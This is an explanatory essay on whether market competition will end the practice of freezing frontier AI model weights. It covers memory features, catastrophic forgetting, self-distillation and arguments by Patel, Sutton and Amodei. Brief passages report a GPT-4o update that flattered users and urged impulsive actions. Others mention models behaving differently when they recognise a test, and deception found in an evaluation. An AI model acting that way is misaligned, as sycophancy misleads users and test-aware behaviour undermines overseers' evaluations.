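# Will competition end the practice of freezing frontier AI models before release?

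## What it means for a model to be frozen

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a program made of a vast number of simple connected units. Every connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to what someone types. When training ends, the developer normally stops changing the weights, tests the model and releases it. A frozen model's weights stay the same from its release until a new version replaces it, even if millions of people use it for months.

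Leading developers mostly freeze their models before release, and people in the field disagree about how long they will keep doing so. Companies want AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, to do the work of employees. Employees get better at their jobs by doing them, but a frozen model's weights don't change after release. However, safety testing depends on the freeze, because the tests that developers and governments run before release apply to one fixed set of weights.

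### From training to replacement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Eventually a new version replaces the old one and the sequence starts again.

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Post-training then turns the raw network into something people can use. Some of this is further training on examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human ratings or an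 automatic check. A training environment is a simulated task that is scored automatically, such as repairing broken software, with a program that checks the result. Before release, the developer chooses every environment, which gives it considerable control over what the model learns.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. The developer freezes the model by picking one checkpoint and making no further changes to its weights.

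Testers then run the checkpoint through benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and this can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Still, a result about fixed weights can apply to more than one product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so Anthropic inferred that its level would be similar. That inference would be much weaker if either product's weights could change after the test.

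When releasing a model, a developer may explicitly promise to keep it frozen. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic tells programmers who build on Claude that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, and that any updated version will ship under a new ID. The software around the weights, including the safety filters and the router that directs requests, can still change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make a model available again after replacing it.

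### What stays fixed when a chatbot remembers someone

The details ChatGPT remembers about a user are not in the model's weights. But because it can bring up a user's camera or diet long after the user mentioned it, regular users may understandably think that the model learns about them.

*Dreaming* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the feature developed. The first version, from April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes became outdated, and the system lost anything it had not saved. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a memory from past chats. The 2026 version also keeps that memory up to date. After the trip, for example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore to say that the user went.

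When the user starts a new chat, the system places relevant notes from memory alongside the question in the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. OpenAI gives the example of a request for help planning the Singapore trip. Without memory, the model offers a standard tourist itinerary, but with memory it plans around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning. The weights can be the same for both answers, since the extra text is enough to change the result. The news site Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

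Notes have the practical advantage that people can read them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can view a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, correct it and delete items, although removing a detail completely also means deleting the chat or file it came from. Nobody can do the same with a habit that training has put into the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares editing such a habit to brain surgery and says researchers do not know how to do it reliably.

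Conversations can still affect the weights, but more slowly. Pressing the thumbs-up button does not change the model that gave the answer, but OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. By default, it does not do this with business, enterprise or education accounts.

### Why new learning can erase old learning

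Letting each conversation adjust the weights directly, instead of using notes, is difficult in large part because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), the psychologist Robert French describes Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's classic demonstration. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right.

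This happens because both sets of sums depend on the same weights. The first round of training found weights that worked for the ones. The second moved them towards values that worked for the twos, without counting mistakes on the ones as errors. People forget too, but more gradually. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), and their memory of these pairs faded rather than vanished when they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

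A toy network trained on arithmetic probably forgets more easily than a modern model does. French reports that a network can sometimes relearn lost material very quickly, so some trace of it must have survived. French also reports that pre-training on a random sample from a very regular domain can eliminate the interference, and frontier models have had a great deal of pre-training. Even so, Transformer reports that forgetting remains a problem in large language models, and that developers contain it by mixing old material in with the new. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests sits in the same weights as everything else, so new learning could overwrite that too.

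### Three levels of continual learning

Continual learning means lasting change in a system's behaviour from its experience in use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) divides it into three levels according to where the system stores what it has learned.

The first level is in-context learning, which barely counts as lasting change. If a user tells a coding agent to stop using a certain library, the instruction stays in the context window and affects everything the agent does until the session ends. The second level can be called written memory, in which the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory works this way, as do the files in which coding agents keep instructions for themselves. The third level is weight learning after release, in which the system's experience in use changes its weights.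 The first two are already in wide use. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the third as a subject of active research.

They also state the distinction formally, with *x* as the user's input and *z* as the system's internal state, which can include earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. The system draws its answer from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), which gives the probability of each possible answer for that state and input. In a completely frozen system, *z* keeps its value from the day of release, so each possible answer to a given question has the same probability for every user on every day. With in-context learning, *z* changes from turn to turn and then resets. Written memory carries part of *z* into the next session while the weights stay fixed. Weight learning changes the weights too.

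Hardly any commercial chatbot is frozen by this standard, since even a follow-up question changes *z*. But "frozen" usually means only that the weights don't change, and this looser sense is the one that matters for whether developers will give up freezing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count a new version as continual learning, nor a single round of fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of data) that a customer orders after release, because neither makes the system adapt continuously and automatically. They also note that written memory and weight learning can each work separately for different users or centrally for everyone. For weights, a shared update reaches all users, and a per-customer update affects one person or organisation.

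### Four steps away from freezing

The end of freezing could therefore mean at least four things, listed here roughly from the smallest departure from freezing to the largest. A developer could adopt them in a different order.

Step 1 is a series of new versions, trained partly on how people used earlier ones and tested before each release. This already happens, and it went wrong with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update it released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and urging them into impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes this to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI released the update even though some testers had felt that the model was slightly off,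 because the offline tests found nothing and users liked it in trial comparisons. Three days after the release, it began restoring an earlier version from a saved checkpoint, which limited the damage. The product kept its name throughout. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had had five major updates since its launch, so a product's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights have changed.

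At step 2, the developer updates the shared weights every few hours, releasing each update only if it passes automatic tests. The coding company Cursor has done this about every five hours. Each update still produces a checkpoint that the developer can test, compare with the previous one and withdraw. But no outside team can examine a model thoroughly if it is replaced within hours. Whether to call the model "frozen" between updates is mostly a choice of wording.

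Step 3 gives each customer separate weights, which learn from that customer's use. A law firm's model would pick up the firm's drafting habits, for example, and diverge from a hospital's model. Part of the technology already exists. Transformer describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds small trainable layers to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. Each set of layers takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google already lets customers tune its Gemini models with them. To reach step 3, the layers would have to update automatically from daily use rather than through a one-time training job. The developer might allow only bounded updates, which limit how far a model can move from the tested checkpoint, but it would still be responsible for thousands of different models.

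Step 4 is open-ended learning with no fixed version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, CodeBot's weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested. This gradual divergence is called drift. The developer could save a checkpoint on any day, but would have no natural point at which to declare a new version and test it again.

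People who disagree about when freezing will end often have different steps in mind. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged continual learning at scale to be still quite far off for frontier models. These forecasts may not conflict, because good written memory or frequent shared updates might well satisfy Douglas without producing anything like CodeBot.

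How far developers go depends first on whether weight learning is needed. Frozen models with long context windows and good notes may be enough to transform the economy, or there may be skills that an agent can only acquire by changing its weights. Much of this depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A new employee may need one correction where a model needs thousands of examples. If weight learning proves valuable, the next question is whether developers can hold off while their competitors are free to go ahead. If they can't hold off for long, it becomes urgent to know what should be ready before they start, including ways to test how a model's behaviour changes over months of use.

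## The case that competition will force models to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued since June 2025 that AI models will have to learn on the job, most recently in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The leading AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of automatically scored tasks will become a general problem-solver, able to pick up almost any job within a single session. Patel doubts that this will work for most jobs, and he thinks the companies are throwing away their most valuable data, the record of what happens when people use their models for real work.

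### Jobs that nobody can rehearse

Patel starts by asking why AI agents have improved much more slowly at computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and programs, than at coding. Reinforcement learning usually does well where success is easy to check, and anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy. His main explanation is that coding tasks are easier to repeat. An AI developer can copy a piece of software with a missing feature a thousand times and let a thousand agents try to add it. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Models need that many attempts because their sample efficiency in training is so poor, about a millionth of a person's by Patel's estimate.

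Developers can get round this by building replicas of popular websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build them cheaply. But nobody can replicate a court case, an election or the first five years of a company. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun those years with small changes to find out which decision mattered. A model would have to learn such work from a handful of real attempts.

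An earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), gives a more ordinary example than running for the Senate. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel answers that people are valuable because nobody has to build a special training pipeline for each part of their job. He thinks it makes no sense to build one for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. He concludes that a company can't automate even a single job by building a fixed set of skills into a model beforehand.

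Some of the information that would improve a model, such as how an organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there, emerges only when the model is used. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a leading developer's compute goes on running models for users, which does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but never allowed to take an internship. This overstates the waste somewhat, since that compute earns revenue and developers already train new versions partly on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a reaction such as a thumbs-up on a chat contains very little of the information an employee picks up in a month.

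Patel has become more optimistic about how soon this could change. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10, and his feedback made no lasting difference. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032, and saw no obvious way to fit such learning into existing models. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that he gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. In that scenario, developers get there gradually by training models on recent experience every week and later every day.

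By December 2025 Patel expected the companies to release something called continual learning within a year, and thought human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. In the 2026 essay he no longer thinks architecture is the bottleneck. He suggests that at the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, and if the person gives it a thumbs up, the underlying model would absorb what the agent learned.

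### Why a longer memory might not be enough

If employees take six months to become useful, a developer could perhaps just fit six months of work into the context window. Models already learn quickly there, often from a single correction. Patel's objection is mainly about memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so that it can refer back to them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with each token. He gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024:

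- The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in total. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token.
- In use, the cache grows by 320 KB per token, which is about 2.6 million bits.
- Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives a gap of about 35 million times.

At that rate, a million tokens of context would take up about 320 GB, more than twice the model's 140 GB. Patel equates an hour of video with roughly a million tokens, so an agent that watched one employee's screen for a 40-hour week would need nearly 13 TB.

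The 35 million figure is a ratio of storage, not knowledge. Much of the cache is probably redundant, and an average over 15 trillion tokens doesn't show how much a model learns from one useful sentence. Newer designs also shrink the cache, as Patel acknowledges. But his calculation does show that keeping everything in raw form quickly gets expensive for a single user, let alone millions. He also suspects that models trained on short tasks won't automatically handle very long ones, and cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that performance can drop when a model is used with a longer context than it was trained on.

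An agent could save space by keeping short notes instead, but Patel thinks notes lose too much. In the June 2025 essay he imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions, however polished, would produce a saxophonist. He had seen a milder version of this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which often undid a hard-won improvement after summarising its session because the summary left out the reason for the change. But playing the saxophone is a physical skill, while much office work consists of facts and rules that people do pass on in writing.

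### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

A model's weights store information compactly, but updating them is a slow way to learn, and a week with one user produces little data. Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Here both are copies of the same model, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. Suppose an agent has spent a week at a London publisher, where the editors have corrected its drafts.

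1. The teacher keeps the whole week in its context. The student starts with an empty context.
2. The student attempts one of the week's tasks, such as writing the text for a book jacket.
3. The teacher goes through the student's attempt and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. The student might put 90% on "color" where the teacher, which has the corrections in its context, puts 95% on "colour".
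4. The training algorithm moves the student's weights towards the teacher's probabilities. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes.

Afterwards the student should write "colour" with nothing in its context to remind it.

The simplest alternative would be to train the model to predict the week's transcript. Patel thinks this is the wrong target, since people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and don't need perfect recall of every working day. Reinforcement learning with one score at the end avoids that problem, but someone has to define the score, and a single number gives little information about which of thousands of tokens contributed to it. Self-distillation needs no score and gives feedback at every token. But Patel admits that once the student makes a serious mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the teacher's feedback on that part is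 of little use. The teacher might have to rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. The method is also limited to what the teacher picked up in context, so if the teacher drew the wrong lesson from the week, the student will learn it too.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version in which the teacher sees an expert's answer to each question instead of a week of work. For a question *x* and an expert demonstration *c*, the student's answers *y* follow the distribution π_θ(*y* | *x*) and the teacher's follow π(*y* | *x*, *c*). Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

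D_KL(π_θ ‖ π) = E[log π_θ(*y* | *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over answers that the student itself produces. (In practice, the divergence in the opposite direction worked better.)

The method needs a good teacher, so the researchers first checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a task of choosing the right software command. It got 42% right on its own and 100% with a demonstration for each question. They then trained one model on this task, chemistry questions and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its "ones" sums. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while learning new ones.

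In a second experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. The direct questions were about facts in a set of Wikipedia articles. The indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on those facts without mentioning them.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
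| Continued training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No weight change, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The last row is a problem for Patel's argument, because the model did slightly better when it could look at the right article, without learning anything. The comparison favors looking things up, since the researchers made sure the system always found the right article, and a real agent searching its notes would sometimes miss it. Even so, the case for changing weights looks weaker for facts than for skills.

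Other results support his argument. Self-distillation helped larger models more. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also helped when a reasoning model was trained on medical answers without the reasoning behind them, which records of real work often leave out. The model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 23.5%. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

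Three tasks that researchers picked, with an expert answer for every question, are still very different from months of unfiltered use. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains, and they leave learning from user conversations to future work. Their student also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, a habit copied from the teacher. A related method, described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), is closer to working conditions because its teacher learns from feedback such as error messages instead of correct answers.

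### A world too big for a fixed model

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from his big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's picture of the world is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he applies this to employment, arguing that people become useful at work by learning about their own part of the world, such as what their particular clients like, and that nobody could have taught them all of it in advance.

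Sutton doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'* (2026) quotes him calling any simulation of the world "microscopic". This counts against one of Patel's more speculative ideas, that a model could build a simulation of its workplace, practise there and update its weights. Patel calls this dreaming, and distinguishes it from a planned Claude Code feature of the same name, which he guesses will mostly have the model write notes for itself. His precedent is EfficientZero, which could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had practised for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But a workplace is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game.

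Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, argued in a talk summarised by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, that algorithms that keep learning and need little computation are a promising approach in a big world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the agent is always smaller than the environment, however large the agent grows. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the paper measures success by how much the agent's predictions improve compared with those of a copy that has stopped learning, so a frozen agent scores zero almost by definition. In the paper's experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes today's language models, also struggled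 to keep adapting.

The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that something in an agent must keep changing, but it doesn't show that the weights must change, since notes can change too. Sutton also doesn't expect today's leading companies to be the ones that succeed. He thinks large language models are the wrong starting point, whereas Patel wants to build on them. In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded their own company, Oak Lab, which gives them a commercial interest in the argument. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) describes their goal as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Hu's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026) reports that Sutton told a conference in July that he couldn't yet build his design and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

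Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) suggests that the wait could be much shorter, because the main ideas may already exist and only need to be scaled up. One is Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024 with a memory module whose weights change as the model reads, and change more when the text is surprising. Another is Hope, by the same researchers, in which some parts of the network update quickly to learn new material and others update slowly to retain it. The researchers taught models two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model forgot the first language when it started learning the second, while a version with three update speeds retained nearly all of it.

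These were small experiments. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, although the researchers also fitted part of the Hope design to an existing model with 8 billion. One reader of Knoche's post also pointed out that developers train models to handle long texts using books and PDFs. Hardly any of that material shows someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so it gives a model little chance to learn how to learn. Knoche's claim that weight learning may be closer than most people assume seems reasonable, but nobody has shown that these methods still work at frontier scale.

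### From useful to unavoidable

Weight learning could be valuable without forcing any company to adopt it, so people who expect competition to end freezing usually have a feedback loop in mind, though often they don't spell it out. On this view, agents that learn from use improve faster and attract more customers, whose work gives them more experience to learn from. Customers who have spent months training an agent don't want to start again elsewhere. A rival that keeps its models frozen falls further behind each month, until it has to adopt weight learning too, regardless of what its safety team thinks.

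In the most dramatic form of the loop, thousands of copies of a model could do different jobs and pool what they learn, whereas a person learns one job at a time. In June 2025, Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly, even without further advances in algorithms.

For the loop to work, what an agent learns from one customer has to help with others. Yet Patel and Sutton both say that agents must learn on the job because each workplace is different, and the more workplaces differ, the less an agent can learn from one laboratory's slides about another's. General skills carry over, but they are also the easiest to train before release. The loop therefore depends on skills that many customers need and that show up only in real use. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, is a small example. Patel notes that it learns from over 400 million requests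 a day, but only because it learns the same thing from all of them, which is what edits people accept. He knows of no product that learns different things for different users.

Pooling experience has other obstacles. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts, where much of the most useful experience would be. Sutton also warns that an agent that absorbs what its copies have learned could lose its mind, since material from outside might change it in ways nobody intended.

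A model that learns from a customer's work could lock that customer in even if nothing it learned helped other customers. Knoche imagines companies paying for a model whose weights keep learning from their own code, documents and internal messages, and points out that a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. A company couldn't take this learning to another supplier as it could a folder of notes, because changes to one model's weights are useless in a different model. But developers save money by processing many users' requests together through one set of weights, and they would lose much of that saving if every user's weights differed. Knoche therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users. If so, pooled learning would come before the strongest form of lock-in, which requires separate weights for each customer.

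The loop also requires that the gain be hard to copy quickly, and Patel is among those who doubt it would be. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that it would be "game set match" for whoever solved continual learning. Patel agrees only if a complete solution appeared suddenly. He expects a rough first version, which other companies would study, reproduce and slightly improve. People made similar predictions about chat data and synthetic data, but the leading companies still overtake one another every month or so.

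A rival that copies a method still lacks the experience that the first company has gathered with it, but Patel expects that advantage to shrink as well. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely meet anything new. He suggests that the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents at work. If errors fell in proportion to *N*^−0.1, where *N* is the number of agents and the exponent is illustrative, a company with twice as many agents as its rival would make only about 7% fewer errors, an advantage that customers might not notice.

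Even if companies could copy each other quickly, one that refused to sell agents that improved with use would have a visibly worse product once several rivals sold them. So Patel's view of competition supports the prediction that weight learning will spread fast after someone makes it work. It gives much less support to the idea that each company must hurry to be first, because a cautious one could let a rival go ahead, watch what happened to the rival's models, and catch up within months.

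## The case that frozen weights are enough

Competition can force companies to adopt weight learning only if customers want something that frozen agents can't give them. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that models with broad training before release and a long context window afterwards could do most of what people expect from AI. If he is right, a company that keeps freezing its models gives up fairly little.

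### Broad training and a long context

Amodei's argument starts with GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet and began to do tasks it hadn't been trained to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in a similar way as developers move from mathematics contests to coding and then to many other tasks. Developers build environments for tasks such as spreadsheet work to add variety, hoping this will lead to general ability, and don't expect to cover every skill.

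The other half of the argument is in-context learning, which Amodei describes as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of how people learn on the job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He told Patel that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI that matches Nobel laureates intellectually and can use a computer as office workers do. He wasn't sure of that, but he was confident the existing approach could bring in trillions of dollars.

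Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read it at the start of a session. Amodei says that customers seldom complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because code is a written record of earlier work, and few other jobs leave one. Amodei answered that this supports his point, because if reading the record replaces six months of learning, then the context window provides what people assumed only experience could. Both could be right, in which case the argument applies to a job to the extent that the knowledge it requires is written down.

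Commercial results partly support Amodei. By his account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025, with models that didn't learn from their users. Patel thinks AI would have spread much further if it could do people's jobs, since employers put up with the trouble of hiring humans. Amodei blames slow adoption. Even Claude Code, which a programmer can install in minutes, has to get past a large company's lawyers and security staff, and then someone has to explain it to 3,000 developers. The revenue shows that frozen models are very useful, but it doesn't settle whether they can do whole jobs, because people will also pay for a tool that does a fifth of one.

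Patel also asked how a context window could hold six months of work. He said that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had grown little in the two years or so since, and that users reported models got worse when the window was very full. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find room in the chips' memory for the stored results that a long context needs.

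Patel's storage arithmetic suggests that longer windows could be expensive even if extending them is an engineering problem. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. If an hour of video takes a million tokens, a recording of everything on the worker's screen would take a billion, a thousand times the window that Amodei was describing. If an agent instead kept 10,000 tokens of text for each hour, it would need only 10 million. So longer windows might hold six months of emails and documents, but an agent that had to watch someone work would need to discard most of what it saw.

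Amodei said that Anthropic was also working on having a single model learn on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two. One of the ideas he mentioned was a longer context, so he may not have meant changing the model's weights. He also said that existing methods would get developers most of the way. That leaves a gap, and a competitor could win customers with an agent that was noticeably better, even if it wasn't essential. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what frozen models can do for the economy than as a prediction that companies will leave them frozen.

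### Notes that outlast the session

If a session can't hold everything, the agent has to decide what to keep. HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an agent could do this without a breakthrough in weight learning. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a set of short memories that every later session will load into its context, such as that this company prefers to communicate in German. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until a later session needs it.

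Coding agents already work roughly like this, but not very well. HunterJay thinks this is mainly because good notes are hard to write. The model has to separate what it learned in the session from what was already in its weights, since a fresh copy of itself will have only the weights. It also has to predict how that copy will respond to the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved a lot of irrelevant details, and HunterJay found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up notes that were irrelevant to the conversation.

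Developers could train this skill before release. In HunterJay's proposal, a model does a task and writes notes, and then fresh copies attempt further tasks with those notes in front of them. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. About 89% of the further tasks would be similar to the first, as if the same employee were doing them, 10% would be quite different, and 1% would be the same task again. The different tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. HunterJay hadn't tested the proposal. Readability is one of the main advantages of notes over weights, and HunterJay points out that the length penalty might push models towards notes too dense for people to read easily.

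The memories accumulate in the context window and will eventually fill it. HunterJay imagines a model called Claude 5 with a window of one million tokens, working on tasks that need 500,000 tokens each, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it runs out of room after 50 days. By then, in this example, the developer has released Claude 5.1. The new model inherits the memories, rewrites them more compactly, and perhaps has a longer window, so it can run for about another 50 days.

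HunterJay made these numbers up to show how much room there is, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The last two rows below use the same formula with different inputs.

| Case | Window | Needed for the task | New memories per day | Days until full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunterJay's main example | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| HunterJay's shorter notes | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
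| Larger tasks | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Longer window | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 150 |

HunterJay regards the main example as close to a worst case. Few people memorise thousands of words of new information every working day and never forget any of it, and most memories could be pointers to the documentation. That seems right for office work. A factory robot might need far more space, since its notes could include a map and a description of every mistake it had made on earlier trips. But the arithmetic only covers how much space the notes take up. A model with half a million tokens of notes also has to find the few sentences that matter for today's task, and experiments are needed to show how well agents do this.

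HunterJay argues that notes would often be better than weight learning even if both worked. When a developer releases a new model, a customer with its own trained weights would have to train them again, whereas the new model can read the old one's notes. Notes don't make a model more intelligent, so improvements in intelligence have to wait for the next version. HunterJay thinks people are similar, because adults keep acquiring knowledge but stop getting better at solving unfamiliar problems.

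Transformer describes the brain as having two systems, a hippocampus that stores new memories quickly and a neocortex that learns from experience more gradually, by a process closer to weight updates. An agent's notes could stand in for the hippocampus, but a frozen model has no equivalent of the neocortex's gradual learning between releases. HunterJay answers that people need the slow system because their working memory holds only about ten items, and that they might manage without it if working memory were large enough to last a lifetime.

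HunterJay also points out that if the gap between versions fell from 50 days to a day or an hour, an agent with good notes and constantly replaced weights would be hard to distinguish from one that learned continuously. By then its developer would be making shared updates so often that it would hardly be freezing its models in the usual sense.

### How much of a job fits in writing

Notes don't help Patel's saxophone student because she has never played the instrument. A frontier model starting an office job is more like a professional saxophonist filling in with an unfamiliar band. The substitute can already play, and needs to know the set list, the tempos and who takes the second solo. A page of notes would cover most of that.

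Whether notes are enough depends on whether training has already given the model the underlying skill, as it has for a lot of office work. A model that can draft contracts doesn't have to learn drafting again at each law firm, but it does need to know that a particular firm puts the governing-law clause last and that one of the firm's clients refuses arbitration. Such facts are easy to write down, but it is harder to explain how to tell a macrophage from something that looks like one, or how to judge that the other side in a negotiation is about to give way. If the model can't already do these things, a longer note is unlikely to help much.

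Taste falls in between. Patel asked Amodei about his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei expected an AI to learn this by studying past interviews and how they were edited, reading viewers' comments, and asking Patel and his staff questions. Most of this material is examples, and people often learn taste from examples when they couldn't state it as rules. Models can apparently do the same, since the one that co-wrote Patel's essay picked up his taste within a session. An agent could save the paragraphs from such a session with his corrections and reread them the next day. It still might not match a human editor with six months' experience, and Amodei gave only about even odds that AI would do so within one to three years.

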